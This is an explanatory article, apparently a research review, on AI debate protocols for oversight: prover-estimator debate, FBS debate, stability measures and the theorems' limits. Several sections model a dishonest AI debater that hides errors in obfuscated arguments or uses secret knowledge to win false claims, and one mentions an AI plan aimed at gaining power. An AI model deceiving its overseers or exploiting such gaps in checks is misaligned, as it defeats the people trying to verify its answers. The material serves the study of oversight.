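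The formal statement may also be about something other than the main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary of that conjecture.

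Checking a formal statement can itself take a lot of work. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, but a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in that classification. Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong statement would probably have been impossible to prove.

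A reader of those definitions has the same problem as the judge, because the text is long and one wrong line could matter. Doubly-efficient debate should suit this task because someone has already written out the whole text. One AI could defend the definitions while another pointed out any that didn't match the textbooks.

Many claims have no adequate formal statement. In the caffeine review, Lean could check the statistical calculations but not whether a trial has a clear flaw. A timeline on the Lean website lists libraries for mathematical statistics and economic theory, both announced in June 2026. An economist could use the economics library to prove that a conclusion follows from assumptions about how buyers behave, but would still need evidence that real buyers behave that way.

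The same is true of the earlier warning that an AI's plan is really an attempt to gain power. Proving or disproving it in Lean would require a formal definition of power and a formal model of the world where the plan would unfold, and people would have to judge whether both were realistic. The debaters could argue about those judgments step by step, as long as they could write all the steps down.

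## Robust and fragile arguments

Spot checks work well when a false conclusion would require many false steps, and badly when it would require only one. Newer debate protocols therefore let Alice leave most of her argument unwritten, as long as a few hidden errors couldn't overturn it.

Suppose Alice claims that a drug works, and everyone agrees to accept this if most of the 99 studies of it are sound and favorable. She says that 66 of them are. If her conclusion is false, no more than 49 really are, so at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he has at least about a 26% chance of picking a bad one at random. If Alice had said 50 studies, a single bad one would be enough to make her conclusion false, and Bob's chance of picking it would be 2%.

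### Stability

The property that separates these two cases is stability. Suppose that each answer about a subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. An argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ if

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \leq \rho\,\varepsilon$$

however the errors happen to coincide. A lower $\rho$ means a more robust argument.

If $\varepsilon$ is 1% for the 66 studies, then on average at most 0.66 of them are wrong. The conclusion changes only if at least 17 are wrong at once. This can happen at most 3.9% of the time, because otherwise the average would be above 0.66. So $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 4. Errors about the other 33 studies don't matter, because they could only add to the majority.

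The value of $\rho$ depends on how close the vote is:

| Favorable studies, out of 99 | Errors needed to overturn the majority | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

In a proof where all $q$ steps must hold, a single error makes the proof fail, so $\rho = q$. With 99 steps that are each wrong 1% of the time, the proof would fail 99% of the time in the worst case, where no two errors occur together. If the errors were independent, it would fail 63% of the time.

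$\rho$ measures how hard errors are to find, so a low $\rho$ doesn't mean that the evidence is strong. A conclusion that rests on one subclaim has $\rho = 1$ even if that subclaim is doubtful, since the conclusion is exactly as likely to be wrong as the subclaim. But Bob then knows which subclaim to check.

### Fractional block sensitivity

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows that $\rho$ equals fractional block sensitivity (FBS), an existing measure from query complexity. Query complexity is the study of how much of its input a computation has to read.

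Fix the rule that combines the subclaims and the answers to them. A sensitive block $B$ is a set of subclaims that would change the conclusion if all their answers were reversed. For Alice's 66 studies, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. FBS is then the solution to an optimization problem:

$$\rho = \max \sum_{B} w_B \quad \text{where } w_B \geq 0 \text{ and } \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \leq 1 \text{ for every subclaim } i$$

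Someone who wants to hide errors spreads weight over the sensitive blocks. The weights of all the blocks that contain a given subclaim can add up to at most 1, so no subclaim looks too suspicious. Multiplying a block's weight by $\varepsilon$ gives the probability that exactly the answers in that block are wrong. Each subclaim is then wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the conclusion changes with probability $\rho\varepsilon$, which is the worst case in the definition of stability.

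If three studies are all favorable and the majority decides, any two of them form a sensitive block, which gives three pairs. Each study belongs to two pairs, so every pair can have a weight of 1/2, for a total of 1.5. If each study is wrong 10% of the time, the majority can be wrong up to 15% of the time. It reaches 15% when each pair fails together 5% of the time and there are no other failures.

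The same number comes from a matching problem, called the dual, for someone who is looking for errors:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{where } t_i \geq 0 \text{ and } \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \text{ for every sensitive block } B$$

Here the weights go on the subclaims. The weights in each sensitive block must add up to at least 1, and the checker keeps the total over all subclaims as small as possible. With three studies, a weight of 1/2 on each makes every pair add up to 1, and the total is again 1.5. If Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, then whenever the conclusion is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$, which is 2/3 in this example.

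*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two problems as packing weight onto blocks and hitting every block with weight on its elements. By a standard theorem about linear programs, the two problems have the same optimal value. The idea goes back to work by Scott Aaronson, Avishay Tal and others. It is also used in the recent proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum speedups, as *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) explains.

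The weights don't have to be equal. Chen and colleagues use a simpler condition, under which the result must stay the same if any small fraction of the answers changes. Li and colleagues point out that this is the special case in which the checker weights all the answers equally. For the drug, picking equally from all 99 studies would give a value of 99/17, or about 5.8. Bob lowers it to 3.9 by ignoring the 33 studies that Alice already counts against her claim.

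### Three levels of argument

Each study in Alice's argument may need an argument of its own, and so may each part of that argument. Suppose every claim splits into 99 subclaims, and this happens three times. The tree then has $99^3$, or 970,299, leaves. If every level has the same $\rho$, errors grow by that factor at each level, so a chance of $\varepsilon$ at the leaves can become $\rho^3\varepsilon$ at the top:

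| What each claim requires | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, and 66 of 99 subclaims are favorable | about 4 | about 64 |
| A majority, and 50 of 99 are favorable | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 subclaims | 99 | 970,299 |

In the robust case, Bob reaches a false leaf in at least about one in 64 debates if he chooses his path by the weights above. When every claim requires all 99 subclaims, $\rho^3$ is the number of leaves, and Bob can do no better than pick a leaf at random.

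Most real arguments would mix these types. A majority of the drug studies might be favorable, but calling any one of them sound may require confirming that the researchers assigned patients at random, recorded the results correctly, and met eight other conditions. That level has $\rho = 10$, so the two levels together have a $\rho$ of about 40. This is much better than 990, the number of conditions across all 99 studies, but an argument with robust evidence at the top can still be fragile further down.

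Even the robust tree requires a very accurate judge. To keep the worst-case chance of a wrong conclusion below 1%, the judge could be wrong about each leaf only about once in 6,400 times. People aren't that reliable on questions like whether a study has a clear flaw.

### Building a robust argument from independent evidence

Independent errors are much less harmful than this worst case. If three studies are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority can be wrong up to 15% of the time when their errors overlap, but only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent.

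The 2025 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses this effect to turn fragile arguments into robust ones. It adapts a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable circuits out of unreliable parts. At each step, the debaters ask several questions that bear on the same fact, instead of just one, and take the majority answer.

In the earlier example, a chain of 1,000 judgments, each 99.9% reliable, had a 37% chance of being right throughout. If three independent judgments decide each step by majority, a step fails only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. The chance that all 1,000 steps are right then rises to 99.7%.

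The theorem applies this at every level of the tree. It assumes that each human judgment in the original argument has $s$ other questions that could replace it, and that each of these is very likely to give the right answer, whatever the answers to the others. Under these assumptions, a robust version of the argument exists. The same result holds if each question is right only two-thirds of the time, but it takes more questions.

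The evidence needed grows quickly with the number of levels, because each level makes several copies of everything below it. With five copies per level, a three-level argument needs $5^3 = 125$ pieces of evidence for each original judgment, and a six-level argument needs 15,625.

The theorem also used an earlier definition of stability, which limited how wrong each answer could be given the answers before it and so restricted how errors could coincide. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected the definition and removed the theorem. The newer definition allows errors to coincide in any way, so voting doesn't make a chain robust. Deciding each of the 1,000 steps by a majority of three raises $\rho$ from 1,000 to 1,500. The improvement from 37% to 99.7% therefore depends entirely on the errors being independent.

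### Knowing whether evidence is independent

Asking more questions can't establish that the evidence is independent. If three judges agree, they may all be right, or they may all have learned the same mistake from the same textbook, and their answers look the same either way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats this as a limitation. People need to find out where the evidence came from in some other way, perhaps through a further debate about its origin.

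Suppose 40 of the 66 favorable drug studies analyze the same patient records. A judge who thinks all 66 are independent and each is 99% reliable will consider 17 simultaneous errors practically impossible. But if the records have a 1% chance of being badly wrong, all 40 studies fail together 1% of the time.

It helps if Alice has to list the shared records as a subclaim, because Bob then has an obvious place to look. If nothing else about those 40 studies is in doubt, this lowers $\rho$ from 3.9 to about 2.5. If nobody mentions the records, Bob may spend his time on the details of individual studies.

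An argument whose evidence only seems independent is more dangerous than one acknowledged to be fragile, because a judge who counts the same evidence more than once may accept a false claim.

### Which claims have robust arguments?

Claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence are the best candidates for robust arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that scientists who pool studies often check robustness already, by leaving out each study in turn and seeing how much the conclusion changes. This test is weaker than requiring a low $\rho$. A majority of 51 out of 99 studies would survive the loss of any one study, but two errors could overturn it, and its $\rho$ is about 25.

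Legal cases can combine robust and fragile arguments. To prove a theft, a prosecutor might have to show that the defendant took something, that it belonged to someone else, and that the defendant meant to keep it. All three claims must hold, but this conjunction does little harm because it is short. If three pieces of evidence support each claim, and any two would be enough, $\rho$ is only $3 \times 1.5 = 4.5$.

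Similarly, a program may fail if any one of its lines is wrong, so a line-by-line argument that it works is fragile. A large set of tests can support the same conclusion without depending much on any single test. But the tests have to cover different ways the program could fail, since a hundred tests that share a wrong assumption add little evidence.

Long mathematical proofs have $\rho = q$ and can't usually be replaced by a vote among pieces of evidence, but computers can check many of them in full. Chen and colleagues cite a related impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan for a single AI that tries to convince a judge. If a computation's output depends on every answer from a black box being right, the judge has to check every answer, so no efficient method works for all computations of this kind.

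Long causal stories are harder, because they are as fragile as proofs but no computer can check them. Suppose a city expects a road toll to raise its tax revenue. Drivers have to switch to buses, the bus company has to add routes, shoppers have to keep coming to the center, and so on for ten links. Even if each link is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has only about a 35% chance of being right. Past tolls in other cities may give good evidence about some links, but every link still has to hold. The earlier warning that an AI's plan is really a way to gain power could easily take this form.

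Better evidence about each link makes the story more likely to be true, but the story still depends on every link. A more robust argument might skip the links and compare tax revenue in many cities that introduced tolls with revenue in cities that didn't. That works only if enough similar cases exist, and they may not for an AI's plan that nobody has tried. Experts rely heavily on taste for questions like which experiment a research team should run next, and it isn't clear what would count as several independent pieces of evidence for an answer.

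## Prover-estimator debate

A reviewer can be almost sure that a program contains a bug without knowing where it is. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, and whoever wrote it probably doesn't know where they are either. In recursive debate, this suspicion doesn't help Bob, because he still has to pick the faulty part.

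In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to say where his probabilities are wrong, and if she can't, she gains almost nothing by lying.

### The rules

In the July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the debate begins with three steps:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question.
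2. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
3. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no. If he said 30%, yes comes up 30% of the time. Alice gets a small reward if the result matches her answer.

A round follows for each of the $d$ levels of the argument tree:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She divides the claim into $q$ subclaims.
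3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and the agreed rule turns it into a yes or a no for the current claim.
5. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. She picks one subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.

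At the end, Alice bets once more, and a person's judgment of the remaining claim replaces the random draw. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, so she can't adapt it to the path the debate took.

The bets test whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose he gave a study a 60% chance of being sound, and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.4 if the draw is yes and loses 0.6 if it is no. If Bob's new probabilities also imply 60%, she breaks even on average. If they imply 90%, she gains 0.3 on average, the difference between his two figures.

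Her reward for each bet also depends on how late in the debate she makes it:

$$r_k = \frac{a_k\,(m_k - p_k)}{\rho^k}$$

Here $p_k$ is Bob's earlier probability, and $m_k$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Alice's bet $a_k$ is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number $k$ counts the levels left, so the stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, the multipliers are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The reward at the start is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, or 1/256. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

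### One hidden error

Suppose a number has exactly one factor among 64 candidates, and neither debater can find it. Alice claims the number has none. Bob knows from a fast test that she is wrong, so he gives her claim a probability of 0%, and she gets no reward at the start.

Alice splits the candidates into four ranges. Bob says that exactly one range contains the factor, and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives every range a 75% chance of containing no factor, but it gives no chance that all four are clear, so it agrees with his earlier 0%. Alice picks a range and splits it again, and the debate continues down to a single number:

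| What Alice has divided the candidates into | Bob's probability that a given part contains no factor |
|---|---|
| Ranges of 16 numbers | 75% |
| Ranges of 4 numbers | 93.75% |
| Single numbers | 98.44% |

Bob's figures are consistent at every level, so Alice gains nothing on average from her earlier bets. At the end, she bets that 98.44% is too low, and the judge does the division. She gains about 0.016 in the 63 cases out of 64 where the number isn't a factor, and loses about 0.984 in the one where it is. Her average gain is exactly zero, as it would be if she bet in the other direction.

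In recursive debate, Alice would win 63 out of 64 debates with the same argument. In prover-estimator debate, she still ends up defending a true statement almost every time, but Bob has already said it is almost certainly true. With $q$ subclaims per claim, his probability for the subclaim Alice picks is usually off by only $1/q$ after one round and $1/q^2$ after two.

### Probabilities that Alice can't improve on

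Equal probabilities work in this example because neither debater has any idea where the factor is. In other arguments, Alice might have a hunch. If she has noticed that the factor is in the top range half of the time, she can gain by saying that Bob's 75% for that range is too high. Bob then needs to lower it to 50% and raise the other three to about 83%.

The proof of soundness repeats this kind of correction. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice has some way to tell his probabilities from the truth, averaged over many questions, the procedure shifts his probabilities to remove her advantage. A standard result about this method, online gradient descent, limits how many corrections Bob can need. After the last correction, he may still not know where any particular error is, but Alice can't predict the direction of his mistakes well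 enough to gain much by betting on them.

Nobody can run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. It proves only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, and training has to find him in some other way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on a version of the protocol, and the models did not learn to reason truthfully.

In the revised proof, Bob is a circuit that can consult Alice at every gate, and its size is at most proportional to

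$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

where $n$ is the length of the question and $\eta$ is the extra reward that Alice can still get on average by exploiting his mistakes. The cost is exponential in $q$ because Bob needs a probability for each of the $2^q$ combinations of answers. With ten subclaims, $2^{3q}$ is about a billion. With the 99 drug studies, it is about $10^{89}$.

The paper therefore assumes that $q$ is a small constant. The claim that Bob needs about as much computing power as Alice makes sense only under this assumption. The formula is an upper limit, so a trained Bob could need less by using shortcuts, such as treating similar studies alike, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that shortcuts exist.

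### Why honest Alice needs a robust argument

The protocol must also reward Alice for a true claim when Bob lies. Her strategy is to always bet in the direction of the truth and to pick the subclaim where Bob's probability is furthest from it.

Suppose Alice correctly says that a drug works, and her argument has three levels, each with $\rho = 4$. Bob says there is a 0% chance that it works. Alice then loses her starting reward of 1/256, but Bob has to give probabilities for the studies. If they imply that the drug works, he contradicts himself and Alice wins her bet. To avoid this, he must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about at least one study, because smaller errors can't overturn the conclusion. Alice picks that study. To defend his probability for it, he must be wrong by at least 6.25 points about some part of it, and so on until a person judges the last claim.

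Bob can stop lying at any point, but he pays the same price whenever he does:

| Where the truth comes out | Bob's error about the claim in dispute | Multiplier | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 100 points | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Second round | 25 points | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Third round | 6.25 points | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Human judgment | 1.56 points | 1 | 1/64 |

Bob can shrink his error by a factor of four in each round, but the stakes grow by the same factor. He saves 1/256 at the start and later loses at least 1/64, so he does best by telling the truth.

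Bob can shrink his error much faster when the argument is fragile. Suppose Alice's true claim requires all 99 of its subclaims. Bob again says 0%, then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a probability of about 99%, only one percentage point from the truth. If he is honest from then on, Alice gains $1/16 \times 1/99$, or about 0.0006. She lost 0.0039 from his first lie, so Bob gains overall by lying about a true claim.

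Bob would give the same probabilities if Alice's argument did contain one hidden error. The bets can't be used to tell a fragile honest argument from an obfuscated one, so the protocol doesn't guarantee a reward for either.

The organizers could let Alice use this argument by making the stakes grow by a factor of 99 instead of 4, but her starting reward would then be about one hundred-millionth of the final stake. The paper estimates that training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful signal, where $\rho$ is the growth factor and $d$ is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 64 debates for $\rho = 4$ and 970,299 for $\rho = 99$.

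Honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Irving explained in a comment on the post that mathematicians can encode a problem so redundantly that a lot of separate evidence supports any true answer. Without the requirement, almost every claim would therefore count as having a robust argument, even if no AI could work out what the evidence was.

### What the theorem guarantees

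The main theorem has two halves:

- **Completeness:** If Alice can answer all the subclaims and her argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ at every level, she can get an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. This holds whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- **Soundness:** Suppose Alice answers a share $c$ of all questions correctly. Then some Bob of the size given above can limit her average reward to at most $c/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$.

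The completeness guarantee allows some exceptions. If Alice's argument is unstable for 1% of questions, and she can't answer all the subclaims for another 1%, the guarantee covers the other 98%.

Soundness doesn't require stability, and it holds even if nobody can answer the subclaims. If Alice uses an unstable argument for a false claim, Bob can still stop her from being rewarded. Stability is needed only to reward true claims, so developers who use the protocol without knowing whether stable arguments exist don't risk rewarding more false claims.

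Together, the two halves make honesty Alice's best strategy. In the example with $\rho = 4$ and three levels, she can get 1/256 by always being right. If she is right 80% of the time, she gets at most $0.8/256 + \eta$, which is less as long as $\eta$ is small enough. In general, if every question has a suitable argument and both sides play as well as they can, the share of wrong answers is at most

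$$1 - c \leq \eta\,\rho^{d+1}$$

To keep this below 5%, $\eta$ must be below about 0.0002. Bob's size grows with $1/\eta^2$, and this factor alone is then about 26 million. More levels or a higher $\rho$ make it larger.

The theorem also gives developers a warning sign. If Alice's average reward is well below $1/\rho^{d+1}$ after training, she is answering too many questions wrongly or lacks suitable arguments for them. A high average reward is reassuring only if Bob is well trained, because Alice can also beat a weak Bob by lying.

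### Who adapts to whom

The guarantee depends on Bob adapting to Alice. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, and the other sees it and responds as well as possible. Alice has to commit first because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from a fixed strategy for Alice. Her best strategy is then the one that earns the most against a Bob who will adapt to it.

The paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update of Alice during training. Otherwise she might find a new way to mislead, and training would reward it before Bob had learned to estimate such claims properly.

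Li and colleagues consider this a much weaker guarantee than one where each debater has a single honest strategy that works against any opponent. Because Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, the researchers expect training to be less stable.

Soundness holds only on average over many questions. Alice may do well in a particular debate with a false answer, as she does in most of the 64 cases in the factoring example. Her rewards in a single debate are therefore weak evidence of whether her answer is right. The protocol is meant to train an AI to answer correctly, and isn't a reliable way to check one important answer.

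The guarantee also depends on the human judgment at the end. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and could word them to make people's judgments contradict each other. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with people or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that this is a big problem. Such a bias could lead to the wrong answer even if people went through the whole argument without a debate, so better debate rules can solve at most part of the problem.

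### An error in the first version

The 2025 preprint contained a mistake in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and they are now coauthors.

The mistake was in the definition of stability. The preprint used conditional probabilities (how likely an answer is given the answers before it), while the revision uses marginal probabilities (how likely an answer is overall).

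The difference matters when errors coincide. Suppose three studies are all sound, and the majority of them determines the conclusion. Bob assigns a 10% chance that all three are flawed and a 90% chance that none are. His marginal probability for each study is off by 10 points, and so is his probability for the conclusion. But given that the first study is flawed, he is certain that the second is too, and this conditional probability is off by 100 points.

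The old definition limited the change in the conclusion only when every conditional probability was close to the truth. It therefore set no limit when Bob lied in this way, even though each study looked almost right on its own. The new definition covers this case because it depends only on the overall error for each study.

The new definition also allows arguments that the old one ruled out. Barnes had noted that the original condition required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, which excluded every argument where errors add up. The new definition lets errors grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level. A claim that depends on three conditions is therefore acceptable with $\rho = 3$, but allowing this growth weakens the training signal.

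### Barnes's objection

In comments on the post, Barnes was impressed by the technical work in the 2025 version but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Barnes also called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and expected a new one. The revision kept the title, though its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

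According to Barnes, the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post. Barnes and Christiano had wanted to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and a judge could always prevent dishonest arguments from winning by rejecting both kinds.

In the RSA-2048 example, prover-estimator debate can stop the dishonest argument about ranges from being rewarded. But the honest argument relies on a proof that the primality test works, and that proof is also a chain of steps that must all hold. If the debaters must argue over it step by step, with no software to check it, a dishonest Bob can give each step a probability that is slightly too low, so an honest Alice has no guaranteed reward.

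Yet the debaters could quickly find any mistake in that proof, while neither can find the factors. Barnes would like a protocol that distinguishes these situations and accepts a long, fragile argument when the debaters could easily find any flaw in it.

Jacob Pfau, who wrote the debate safety case with Irving and others, asked why the result shouldn't change people's views. Pfau thought it should matter to most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, unless they had already understood that such arguments threaten only completeness. Barnes replied that this had been the point all along.

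Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment, and the post acknowledges that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. So there was little disagreement about what the theorem proves. Prover-estimator debate removes the reward for obfuscated lies, at least on average and when Bob is well trained, but it doesn't help the honest debaters in the physics experiments unless they can find better arguments.

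Barnes thought the honest debaters in those experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. If so, obfuscated arguments would be a rarer problem in practice, with or without the new theorem.

Both sides wanted experiments to find out. Irving said that most studies since 2020 had been too small or otherwise too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and wanted the experiments to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin.

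Pfau suggested using questions like "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to test how often robust arguments exist. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking its logic doesn't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue about which proof an author would find natural, and Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

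### Bob has to know what Alice knows

Bob's probabilities protect him only if Alice can't improve on them. Suppose she knows which of the 64 candidates is the factor, perhaps because she made the number herself. Bob doesn't know, so he gives the same probabilities as before. Alice avoids the range with the factor, reaches a number she knows isn't a factor, and says that Bob's 98.44% is too low. She is right every time and gains 1/64. If she had told the truth at the start and Bob had agreed, she would have gained 1/256, so she gains four times as much by lying.

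When a reader asked about this case, Irving replied that the paper assumes the debaters share the same knowledge and methods, as copies of one model would. The theorem includes this assumption by letting Bob draw on Alice's abilities at every step. Irving thought that Alice shouldn't be able to hide anything from a similar Bob who can also see her reasoning or the text she is working from. He expected a stronger or very different model in Alice's role to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

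Self-play meets part of this requirement, since both debaters start with the same abilities. But copies of a model can still have different information if one has read a file the other hasn't, or planted a bug in a program during an earlier task. To apply the theorem to an AI agent that has worked on a project for days, developers would have to give Bob access to its notes and records. They would also need some assurance that the agent had kept nothing important out of them.

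Chen and colleagues study a single AI with no opponent partly because they doubt that it is realistic to assume equally able debaters. Developers have some control over whether the debaters are equally able, since they can train two copies of the same model. Equal knowledge is harder to ensure, especially if an older, weaker model supervises a new AI system.

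## A simpler protocol and a proof of its limits

Prover-estimator debate stops lies only if Bob knows about as much as Alice does. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published FBS debate, a protocol that drops this requirement. It is named after fractional block sensitivity (ρ), which measures how easily a few hidden errors can overturn a conclusion. Bob checks that Alice's argument isn't too fragile, then picks a part of it at random, instead of estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true.

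### The rules

Before the debate, the organizers set a limit on ρ, the number of levels $d$, and the rule that combines subclaims. Alice answers the question, and each level then has three steps:

1. Alice divides the current claim into $q$ subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If these answers don't add up to the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob computes ρ for this division. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
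3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the calculation of ρ. The next level is about that subclaim.

After $d$ levels, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

Suppose the limit is 4 and Alice says that 66 of the 99 drug studies are sound and favorable. Then ρ is about 3.9, so Bob ignores the other 33 studies and picks one of the 66 at random, with equal probability. If she says only 50 are, ρ is 50, which is above the limit, and she loses at once. Bob can prove his objection by pointing out that an error in any one of the 50 would overturn the majority.

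In FBS debate, Bob doesn't need to know which studies are bad, whereas in the original theorem about debate he had to find the false subclaim himself. A short program with a source of random numbers could do his whole job, though an AI that knows where the flaw is can do better by going straight to it. The calculation is easy for a majority vote but could be slow for a complicated rule with many subclaims, because there can be almost $2^q$ sensitive blocks.

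### Why random picks catch lies

Suppose Alice's answer about the current claim is wrong, and her division has passed both checks.

1. At least one of her answers about the subclaims is wrong. If all of them were right, the agreed rule would have given the right answer about the claim.
2. Let $B$ be the set of all her wrong answers. Reversing them would make every answer right and change the conclusion, so $B$ is a sensitive block.
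3. To compute ρ, Bob gave each subclaim a weight $t_i$, and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. This includes $B$, even though Bob doesn't know which subclaims are in it.
4. All the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so

$$P(\text{Bob picks a wrong answer}) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} t_i}{\sum_j t_j} \geq \frac{1}{\rho}$$

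Alice therefore escapes at any one level with probability at most $1 - 1/\rho$. If she doesn't escape, she has to defend another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After $d$ levels,

$$P(\text{Alice loses}) \geq \frac{1}{\rho^d}$$

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, one debate catches a lie at least once in 64 tries. An honest Alice with a robust argument never loses, so the organizers can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss:

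| Number of debates | Chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1.6% |
| 64 | at least 64% |
| 191 | at least 95% |
| 293 | at least 99% |

Each debate takes one human judgment, while the full tree has 970,299 leaves.

Rejecting an answer after one loss makes sense only if the judge never errs. If people misjudge 1% of leaves, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time. The organizers would therefore have to recheck each losing leaf, for example by asking several people, before rejecting her answer.

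### What the new protocol improves

The soundness guarantee in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* holds only on average over many questions. FBS debate has a guarantee that holds for every question, so people can check one important answer by repeating the debate.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. If the claim is true and Alice has a robust argument, she wins by being honest, whatever Bob tries. Bob's random picks catch her at the rate above if the claim is false, however she argues. This should make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob has to keep adapting to Alice, but Li and colleagues don't test this. Alice could still win up to 63 out of 64 debates with a false answer.

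Alice also gains nothing from secret knowledge. In the earlier example with 64 candidates, she knew which one was the factor and steered the debate away from it. In FBS debate, Bob chooses the range each time. If Alice makes three splits into four ranges each, Bob has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the factor, whether or not she knows where it is.

But Bob finds the factor no faster than he would by picking candidates at random. For RSA-2048, he would need about $10^{308}$ debates. The organizers have to limit ρ and the number of levels $d$ so that they can run about $\rho^d$ debates. These limits exclude Alice's argument about ranges, but they also exclude many honest arguments. FBS debate works for the same claims as prover-estimator debate, and Alice still has to find a robust argument and answer every subclaim correctly.

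### Why other protocols can't do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, every protocol has a cost of about $\rho^d$. The earlier result about 50 spot checks is a special case. The theorem again treats the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker, which can find out whether a leaf is true only by asking for a human judgment. Suppose every division in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the checker may be wrong with probability at most $\delta$, whether the claim is true or false. The number of judgments $m$ must then satisfy

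$$m \geq (1 - 2\delta)\,\rho^d$$

With $\rho = 4$, three levels and a 5% chance of error, the checker needs at least 58 judgments. FBS debate needs 191 to catch 95% of lies, which is at most about three times the best possible number. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, any checker needs at least 900 judgments.

The proof compares a true version of the argument with a false one. In the false version, people would judge a few leaves differently, which overturns the conclusion. Alice behaves exactly the same in both versions, so the checker can notice the difference only by asking about one of the changed leaves.

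Someone who wants to hide the changes can first record how often the checker asks about each leaf in the true version, then randomly pick a set of leaves to change, using the weights for hiding errors that define ρ. At the top level, each subclaim has at most a $1/\rho$ chance of being in the changed set. The same holds inside each changed subclaim, so after $d$ levels, any particular leaf changes with probability at most $1/\rho^d$. A checker that asks $m$ questions hits a changed leaf at most $m/\rho^d$ times on average. At least one possible set is hit no more often than this average, and changing its leaves gives the false version. If the checker asks ten questions when $\rho^d = 64$, it accepts some false version at most 16 percentage points less often than the true one.

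Bob is part of the checker, so $m$ includes his predictions of what people would say. The theorem therefore limits the total work, not the time people must spend. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could settle the same tree with one human judgment, but the debaters would have to examine every leaf. In FBS debate, Bob could likewise follow 293 paths, predict the judgment at the end of each, and show a person only a leaf where he disagrees with Alice. If his predictions are good, even a million paths might be practical.

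### What the proof assumes

The theorem is about checking one particular tree. It doesn't rule out Alice finding a more robust argument for the same claim, which would take less work to check.

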